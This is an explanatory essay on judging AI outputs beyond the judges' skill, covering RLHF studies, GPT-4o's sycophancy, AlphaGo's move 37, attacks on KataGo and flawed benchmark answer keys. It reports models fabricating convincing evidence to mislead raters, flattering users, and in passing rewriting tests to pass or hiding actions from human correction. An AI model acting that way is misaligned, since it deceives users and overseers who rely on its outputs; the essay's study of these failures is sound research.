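The raters were more capable than a typical crowd. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after dropping ten who did badly in training. These raters had the passage and three minutes for each question, and earned double for a correct verdict. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The raters judged outputs from before and after the model's training without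 knowing which were which.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

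| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, raters misjudged the reading answers 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

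The raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort. But after training, the reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programming model's code became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests a student had written but only 26.8% of the full set.

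When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This supports their explanation that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the code from this work, intending to build on it. They noticed that their trained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, because the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that in about 86–88% of the examples, the shortened story did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

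The reward model was in an even worse position because it received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but couldn't check a quotation or a claim about the plot. Since the main model usually couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could only make the arguments more persuasive.

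Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had the main model reason before answering. They tested only the version with the reward model based on Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%.

They also ran the new setup with the original shortened stories. The model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text alone therefore did not cause the original decline. The older language model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed. The large gain in accuracy did depend on the full story.

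The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people checking a long document in a few minutes can't verify everything. They added that judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole story either, and that truncation is common in training software outside the richest companies.

This reply has some merit for questions that raters can't check. An Arena voter who asks about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as a reward model without the story. But the reply fits this experiment poorly, because the paper didn't mention the restriction and its own raters could read the passage. The judges in the earlier experiments also had other help in checking an argument. The reply also doesn't explain why the main model should be unable to read the story it was answering questions about.

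In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, the version trained on judgements of arguments, or the programming experiment. They found that roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions were cut short and that the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't test how much this affected the results. Their repaired reading model still got 28% of answers wrong, and nobody has tested whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than the old ones.

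The human measurements are still valid. Raters who were paid to be accurate accepted many more wrong outputs after the model was trained, so a model can become more persuasive without becoming more correct when its reward doesn't distinguish the two. The reading results no longer show that this happens in ordinary RLHF, because developers would normally let both models see the text. The programming result is weakened less, but its reward was based on two easy tests instead of a model of human preferences. The increases of 18 to 24 percentage points shouldn't be taken as an estimate for commercial chatbots.

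### Paid raters and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but that the feedback came from users rather than paid raters. The two kinds of feedback are easy to confuse because both can take the form of a preference for one answer over another.

A paid rater usually reads a prompt that someone else wrote, follows instructions about what counts as a good answer, and can lose the job for careless work. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such raters would misread what the user wanted. A user knows what they wanted but has no instructions, and may click thumbs-up because an answer was correct, kind or what they hoped to hear. Like Arena's voters, users can judge whether an answer suits them but often can't tell whether it is true, and they may like it because it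 repeats their own mistake.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, showed what can happen when user reactions count for too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

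In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained the model's sycophancy, or tendency to agree with or flatter users, by saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second post, on 2 May, OpenAI added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks alongside the other rewards used in training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

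The thumbs data was probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data. The posts are good evidence of how the company made its decisions, but weaker evidence of how much each change contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not specifically flagged sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and released the update, which it later said was the wrong call.

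OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. That treats approval as evidence, which can be misread or outweighed by other evidence. If approval had defined a good answer, there would have been nothing to regret, since users in the test had approved. The withdrawal also rested partly on human judgement, including further user feedback, but those judgements came after several days of real use.

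### When training rewards agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when approval will push a model towards agreement, which the GPT-4o posts don't explain. The condition applies to prompts in which the user states or implies something false, where possible answers either agree with the user or correct the user. Training increases agreement if the agreeing answers tend to have higher rewards, and reduces it if the corrections do.

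With light training, the change in how often a model agrees with a mistake depends only on the average rewards of agreeing answers and corrections. Extreme rewards matter more as training gets heavier, because the formula for the trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can then increase agreement even when corrections score better on average. If the starting model almost never agrees with a given mistake, moderate training has little agreement to amplify.

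A few excellent corrections that raters recognise can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, so training can make a model more likely to correct the user even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose an agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes against each of nine possible corrections, but only 1% against a tenth that is exceptionally clear. It wins 54% of the votes overall. But the reward model uses the logarithm of the odds, which averages 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09. The corrections therefore have the higher average reward, and light training makes the model more likely to correct the user.

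Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions with known answers and added a mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

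They then generated several new answers to each prompt without telling the model which side to take, and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, choosing from more answers increased the share of selected answers that endorsed the mistake. On the other prompts, it reduced that share. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the same selection procedure had opposite effects, as the theory predicts. It also means that the reward model scored truthful answers higher on most of these prompts.

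The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect training, and the experiment covers only simple factual mistakes. A high score for agreement also doesn't prove that the raters preferred agreement, since a real reward model can predict their preferences incorrectly.

Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. But this requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. The penalty works for questions with an established answer, where the developer could also reward correctness directly, but it is much harder to apply when the truth is in doubt. Penalising all agreement instead would lower the reward even when the model correctly agrees with users.

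### How people rate flattery

Recent experiments suggest that what people like in a chatbot is more complicated than flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

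These people seem to have known that they were not choosing the best advice. A training system that records only their choices would not capture this, and a reward model fitted to those choices would favour the sycophantic chatbot whether or not people thought its advice was best.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model. Three were instructed to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no added instructions. They first measured how often each version answered factual questions correctly when a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. They then randomly assigned each participant one version. About 200 people discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and about 200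 others used it for feedback on two emails.

| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lower for respect and satisfaction than all other versions |
| None | 59.6% | No significant difference from the agreeable versions |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | No significant difference from the default version |

The most accurate version was the least popular, and people trusted it less than the default version. Making the default version more flattering won it no more approval and ruined its accuracy under pressure. The default version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, so it may have been agreeable enough for most people.

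Accuracy and approval conflict less directly than the table suggests, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected ratings in policy discussions and email editing, where there was often no single correct answer. Participants did not reject correct answers in favour of false ones. They may have disliked the accurate version's bluntness, and a more tactful version might have been equally accurate and more popular. The four versions also didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or in the quality of the finished emails, which an AI model graded. Still, a developer who relied only on satisfaction ratings would have chosen one of the less accurate versions.

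Obvious flattery can reduce approval. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read scenarios describing conflicts at work or in private life, followed by AI replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point, then fell when the praise became excessive. Because the participants read prepared scenarios, they were closer to paid raters than to users. People may notice excessive praise more quickly when someone else is receiving it.

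Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to prefer an answer that says so, while an independent rater might not share the mistake. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture, since the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people judging replies to their own messages, but that update changed too many things at once to confirm it. A proper test would collect two sets of ratings for the same answers, one from the people who asked and one from people who didn't, and train a separate model on each. If the conjecture is right, the model trained on the askers' ratings should agree with more of their mistakes. Using independent raters would only partly solve the problem, because a misconception that most people hold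 would appear in both sets.

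## Move 37 and the judging of play stronger than the judges

Experts can often spot false answers that come from a misconception most raters share. They are less help when a program does something no expert would have tried. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won four of the games, and in the second it played a move that professional commentators at first thought was a mistake.

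### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones never move, but players capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In this match White received 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point ruled out ties.

Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge of the board, because the edge already forms one side of the boundary. Players count lines inwards from the edge. A stone on the third line mainly claims territory along the edge. One on the fourth line gives up some of that security for *influence*, meaning strength that helps in later fights towards the centre.

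Lee, playing White in game 2, had a stone on the fourth line on the right side. With move 37 AlphaGo played a *shoulder hit*, placing a black stone diagonally next to Lee's on the side facing the centre. This presses the opponent towards the edge. The usual answer is to extend along the line, which gains territory there while the attacker builds strength facing the centre. Shoulder hits are routine against third-line stones, but against a fourth-line stone the attacker has to play on the fifth line, which lets the opponent enclose a strip four lines deep. Players thought this far too generous. DeepMind later wrote that Go players usually avoid exchanges that "pay a definite price for uncertain profit".

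Move 37 puzzled the commentators. According to Google Arts & Culture, one said "I think we're seeing an original move" while checking his screens for an error. Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated in English, wrote in the American Go E-Journal that the move really surprised him. Some of AlphaGo's earlier moves had been just as puzzling. SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reported that one commentator thought they might be mistakes that had put Lee slightly ahead.

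Opinion of the same moves changed within hours of AlphaGo's win, once everyone knew the result. Go software developer Anders Kierulf reviewed the game that day in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016). He lists two early moves that broke with professional habit and credits the "creative shoulder hit" with making one of them work. Lee told reporters that he had never felt he was leading (*AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol*, American Go E-Journal, 2016).

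### What one in ten thousand measured

After the match, Google said that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of "being played by a human". This figure is only an estimate of how rarely people would play the move, though people often repeat it as a measure of the move's brilliance.

The estimate came from a neural network trained to predict human moves. After 36 moves the board had 325 empty points. The network's probabilities for these points must add up to one, and experts seriously consider only a handful, so most of the others get a very low probability. Many of those are bad places to play. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, made the same point in remarks that Google Arts & Culture published, saying that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, but a move is only creative if it is also effective.

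Even as a measure of rarity, the figure is rough. Google's *AlphaGo* reports that the network learned from 30 million moves by human experts and predicted the next one correctly 57% of the time. That is good for Go, but it is little evidence of how accurate the network is on moves it rates as nearly impossible. The games also came from an online server where most of the players were strong amateurs, so the figure doesn't directly describe professionals of Lee's standard. Nor does it support the claim by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, that no experienced human would ever have played the move.

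### How AlphaGo chose it

AlphaGo combined two networks with a search through possible continuations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a *policy network*, which proposes moves, and a *value network*, which predicts the winner from a position. The policy network first learned by imitating people. AlphaGo then played against versions of itself, and training adjusted the networks according to which side had won. The value network learned from positions in such games, each labelled with the eventual winner rather than with a person's score of how promising it looked.

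The search works by following one line of play after another and recording how each turns out. Silver (2016) introduced the method, in which the search always extends the move with the highest priority:

priority = Q + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of the lines that began with this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. For an untried move, Q is 0. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of lines the search has followed from this position, and n is how many of them began with this move.

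Suppose a conventional move has P = 0.5 and an average result of 0.04, and nine in ten lines so far have started with it. An untried move has P = 0.0001. After 10,000 lines, the conventional move has the higher priority, 0.07 against 0.05. After 100,000 lines, the conventional move's priority would be 0.05 and the other move's would be 0.16 if it were still untried, so the search must have tried it by then. If the results are good, the move's Q rises and the search explores more lines that start with it. AlphaGo finally plays the move it has explored most.

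Human habits therefore affected how soon AlphaGo looked at a move, but whether it kept looking depended on its estimate of who would win. AlphaGo could play move 37 even though a network trained on human moves put the chance of a human playing it at one in ten thousand.

### Whether the move was good

AlphaGo played 106 moves in game 2, and its win can't show which of them deserve the credit. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win. On the day of the game, the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk instead blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime, as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports. A stone can also become useful by luck, or because the player who placed it steers later play towards it.

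Move 37 has a correct evaluation in principle. Since ties are impossible, every position is a win for one side or the other under perfect play. A move is a mistake in the strictest sense if it turns a won position into a lost one. But nobody can calculate perfect play that early in a game of Go, so the best available evidence is the judgement of a stronger player.

KataGo, a Go program released in 2019, is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, and it learned from won and lost games rather than from human opinion. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis is that Black should have made another exchange of moves before playing the same shoulder hit, so the idea was sound but the timing could have been slightly better.

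KataGo's main developer has since given a fuller and less flattering account of move 37. Modern programs' estimates of who is winning barely change over that move and the next few. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. A recent KataGo network gives the shoulder hit a probability of around 25% before any search, so the move isn't unusual for such a program. This is compatible with DeepMind's figure of one in ten thousand, because KataGo's network predicts what a strong program would play and DeepMind's predicted what people would play.

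The commentators who suspected a mistake were therefore wrong, but so are the later accounts that credit the move with winning the game. It was one of several good moves, and people remember it because it surprised them and AlphaGo went on to win.

### The same surprise from real mistakes

Three days later, in game 4, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones at move 78. Google gave this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37. Redmond called it "really brilliant" after the game, and it won Lee his only game of the match.

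AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant the output of the value network. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that this output was about 70% at move 79 and fell steeply at move 87, so the program's estimate of its chances was badly wrong for eight moves. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* reported that some of its moves in that game looked more like mistakes than strategies, and they were mistakes. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for the fault. A member of the team later suggested that the right answer lay too deep for the search to reach, or that the value network had been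 trained on too few similar positions.

Redmond spent the following day going over the game. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that he was then convinced that move 78, which he had called brilliant, didn't work, because a correct reply would have refuted it. Moves 37 and 78 were equally improbable and equally admired, but only move 78 decided its game, and it was probably unsound.

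Game 5 was a harder case. AlphaGo, now playing White, let Lee capture a group of its stones on the left side. Redmond thought move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. *Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), DeepMind's published commentary, focuses on move 58, after which the group died. Fan Hui, who wrote the commentary, calls the choice foolish for anyone looking for the best move and says AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. He also found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed, and that the dead stones later helped it profit elsewhere. The estimate passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144, and Lee resigned at move 280.

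AlphaGo's sacrifice was probably an inferior move, though it won anyway. The steady estimate is weak evidence that the sacrifice was harmless, since a similar estimate had stayed at 70% after the blunder in game 4. The win is somewhat better evidence, but a few moves after the sacrifice Lee made what Fan calls a tremendous blunder, perhaps because the capture had made him overconfident.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

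A long record of victories doesn't guarantee that a program is right about a particular position either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

The attacker won by luring KataGo into building a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late. An amateur player on the research team learned the method and beat strong Go programs without a computer's help during the games.

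KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence, along with repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the same encirclement.

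A competent amateur could have told KataGo's developers that the ring was in danger, although the superhuman program missed it. On move 37, the human experts had been wrong and AlphaGo right. It would therefore be a mistake to define a good move by either KataGo's evaluation or the commentators' judgement.

KataGo's evaluation of move 37 is still fairly trustworthy. According to its developer, modern programs are strongest in positions with many reasonable options and no sharp tactics, and weakest where a long sequence has to be calculated exactly. Move 37 was played in the first kind of position, and the encircled ring is a different kind of weakness.

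The attacks also show a limitation of outcome checks. The attacker's moves beat KataGo but were poor against almost anyone else. How far a win supports a general claim about the quality of the play therefore depends on the opponent.

### Training AlphaGo on human comparisons

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo by RLHF. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes the thought experiment. People would compare two Go positions at a time and choose the one they preferred. About 100,000 such comparisons would train a reward model, which Karpathy called a "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the model scored highly.

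Raters would probably do well near the end of a game, when the territories are nearly complete and a strong player can count them. Early positions are harder to judge. Suppose nine in ten raters preferred the board after a conventional reply to the board after move 37. A reward model fitted to their choices would score the conventional position ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points higher. If β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, were 1, training would then cut the already very low odds of move 37 against the conventional move to a ninth of their starting value, even if move 37 won more games.

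AlphaGo could also exploit the reward model's errors, such as high scores for strange arrangements of stones unlike any in the 100,000 comparisons. In a passage Willison quotes, Karpathy says models learn to do this so quickly that developers can't run RLHF for long.

The real AlphaGo also began by imitating expert human games, but it was then rewarded for winning, even when it departed from what experts do. In the thought experiment, human opinion would supply both the starting point and the reward.

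Karpathy acknowledged that most work for chatbots has no equivalent of winning a game, and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. But developers can test the Python program by running it and comparing its output with the original's, whereas a joke has no test apart from people's reactions to it. Karpathy also said that nobody had yet convincingly shown that language models could be trained on such rewards at scale. This is now out of date, at least for mathematics and programming, where developers routinely reward models for answers that a computer can check.

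### The claim of a ceiling

In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalized this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. In training based on what they call "human prejudgement", an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. If the expert underrates a good strategy, the system is never rewarded for it and can't learn it. Silver and Sutton conclude that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They propose using *grounded rewards* instead, which come from what happens after the system acts, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material.

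Human judgement can still supply a grounded reward in their scheme if it comes after the outcome. A person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Redmond and the other commentators first judged move 37 before they knew how the game would go, so their first judgements were like the expert's opinion of the recipe.

The argument is right about strategies that raters reject on sight. But a system trained on human judgement can surpass the people who judge it, so "impenetrable ceiling" is too strong. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced, as with the simulated robot's backflip. Fan wrote that AlphaGo's move 40 in game 5 "had surpassed our imagination", but that everyone agreed it was right once they had seen it. Raters who react like that could have rewarded the move without having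 thought of it themselves.

Search can also turn ordinary judgement into superhuman play. Until 2020 the chess program Stockfish evaluated positions with a human-written formula, with terms for familiar ideas such as king safety. It applied this formula to millions of positions many moves ahead and played far better than any human. However, its developers tested proposed changes over thousands of games and kept those that won more, so outcomes helped correct the human ideas. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, still beat Stockfish.

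The judges can also improve. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw it play creatively. After game 4 another Korean professional, Song Taegon, said players were rethinking moves they had considered bad. A year later Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, told Google DeepMind (2017) that no move was impossible any more. A rater who preferred the conventional move in 2016 might choose the shoulder hit today. If a ceiling exists, it depends on what the raters know at the time, and the results of play can raise it, but another vote by the same people cannot.

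Some of this new opinion may be deference rather than understanding. After AlphaGo won three games in a row, experts had good reason to assume that a strange move was deep. Google's own summary of game 5 describes an early move that "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". Someone who would say that about any move by a strong program is no longer judging the move. A test of whether people have learned anything has to give them new positions without telling them what the program played.

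### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran such a test in chess. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept only the ideas that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, and discarded any that seemed too familiar from human games.

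Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions that illustrated the ideas, studied such positions together with AlphaZero's moves, and chose moves in a final set they had not seen before. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last set than in the first.

This is better evidence of learning than praise for a famous move, because the grandmasters had to apply the ideas themselves. With four participants and no comparison group, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the ideas rather than from practice with that style of puzzle. The answer key was AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with a stronger player rather than correctness. That is a reasonable standard for chess at this level, though a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative would have lost the point. The selection also favoured ideas that were easy to teach. The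 study shows that people can learn some superhuman chess, but not how much of it they couldn't learn.

This kind of learning doesn't necessarily let people explain a move. KataGo's developer thinks the reason for move 37 is mostly a feeling for which positions will turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves, and doubts that anyone could put it usefully into words. Professionals may now share some of that intuition after years of practice with Go programs. The developer considers the programs' quick and consistent feedback more valuable to human players than any new opening. Lee wrote in *8 years later* (2024) that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies.

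### Rewards outside a board game

Winning is an unusually convenient reward because the rules of Go define it exactly and it is the player's whole goal. Silver and Sutton propose extending grounded rewards to goals that are much less clearly defined. If a user asks an AI system to "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user reported being.

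Steven Byrnes, who researches how to control reinforcement-learning agents, replied that such measurements don't establish what people want. A sufficiently capable agent rewarded for heart rate and steps would have a reason to force the user to exercise, or to interfere with the tracker. The same problem already occurs on a small scale. In a boat-racing game, one program learned to spin in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may rewrite the tests so that they always pass.

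User feedback is supposed to correct such failures, and Silver has argued that a system that noticed people's distress would change course before doing serious harm. Byrnes objects that the feedback only chooses between mixtures of measurements, and that choosing well doesn't help if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every mixture. He also warns that an agent good enough at planning would treat human correction as another obstacle and might hide what it was doing.

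Byrnes accepts that developers can keep fixing these problems by trial and error for now. He predicts that this method will eventually fail catastrophically with a kind of agent that nobody has built yet, so his prediction is based on reasoning about how such agents would learn rather than on a test. He also thinks a solution probably exists. Silver and Sutton describe their proposal as a sketch and accept that it can't guarantee that an agent's goals will match people's.

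His narrower point, that a measurement can be real and still be the wrong thing to reward, doesn't depend on predictions about future agents. Silver and Sutton's own list of grounded signals includes profit, visits and "likes". A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer comes after the user has read it, so it is a consequence of the answer, not an expert's prediction of one. OpenAI nevertheless found that rewarding such clicks probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The clicks accurately recorded that users were pleased, but pleasing them was only part of what OpenAI wanted the model to do. However many outcomes are observed, someone still has to decide which ones count as success.

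## Expert verdicts and answer keys at the limit of expertise

For difficult subjects, test makers usually replace the crowd with experts, who write each question and its answer. These answers form the *answer key*, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. Using experts avoids many of the mistakes that non-experts make, but few people can check the experts, especially once the model knows as much as they do.

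Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. A solver that gets every question right then scores 95%. A solver that scores 98% must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 3% of the questions, perhaps because it learned from the same faulty textbook or had seen the key. If the key defined correctness, the second solver would be the better one.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as solvers improve. In the table below, 5% of the key's answers are wrong, the solver errs independently of the key, and the two never give the same wrong answer.

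| Solver's true accuracy | Score on the test | Share of rejected answers that are in fact right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 7% |
| 95% | 90% | 49% |
| 99% | 94% | 83% |

If a weak solver disagrees with the answer key, the solver is probably wrong. But if the solver is right 99% of the time and about 5% of the key's answers are wrong, about five in six disagreements come from errors in the key.

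### Fifty physics calculations

Theoretical physics may have reached the bottom row of that table. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists around the world. Many adapt a result from a recent paper, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. One of the few that a non-physicist can follow is about a game. Two players sit in different holes, a third hole is empty, and neither knows where the other is. They take turns ordering an air strike on any hole, and the first to hit the other wins. The solver has to find each player's best strategy and chance of winning.

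OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 each. It could search the web and write programs. Without web search, it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46 right.

The organisers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They rechecked those problems with the physicists who had contributed them and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

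Reworking the calculations settled these disputes. A vote would have been little use because few other people could have judged any one problem. A calculation error occurs at a particular step, so anyone who can follow the working can confirm it, whoever first suspected it. The same experts produced both the original key and the corrections, but the corrected key deserves more trust because a disagreement had given them a reason to look harder.

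The procedure can't catch errors that Astra and a physicist shared, though, and these are more likely because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. An expert who knows the model's answer may also keep looking for a mistake until their answers match, as some of the people who relabelled ImageNet adopted GPT-4o's suggestions. This risk is smaller for a calculation than for a photograph, because the expert has to say which step was wrong.

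Astra's one remaining miss is hard to interpret. The problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it, with at most five terms and round coefficients. The problem setter knew the equation, but the solver has only the curve to work from. Chandra and colleagues say that the intended solution also involves some play on the terms of the question. None of the five models they tested found it, so Astra's miss is only weak evidence of a gap in its physics.

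### Humanity's Last Exam

Errors are much more common in some widely used tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote on dozens of subjects, intended as the last academic test of its kind that AI models would need. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

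According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Both sets of checkers could also have made mistakes, as could the published papers. Even at an 18% error rate, a perfect solver would score only 82% on such questions.

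The makers kept only questions that leading AI models failed, which probably raised the error rate, as the same practice did in ImageNet-Hard. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter discards 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%.

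In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit the exam's physics questions and five other physics tests. Of the 202 exam questions considered, the physicists audited the 98 on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 86 of these failures to the question or the answer key, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model.

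Grading errors can be very simple. On another of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key had the same quantity written as (√6/18)P, but the automatic grader gave no credit. The model also made real mistakes. In all four attempts at one exam question, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

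After the auditors removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model did not get more answers right, since the old score corresponds to about 96 correct answers out of 202 and the new one to about 91 out of 116. Removing questions that a model failed raises its score whether or not they were faulty, so the new score is only as trustworthy as the auditors' verdicts on the removed questions. It may also include answers that reproduce errors in the answer key, because the auditors did not examine the questions that the model appeared to get right.

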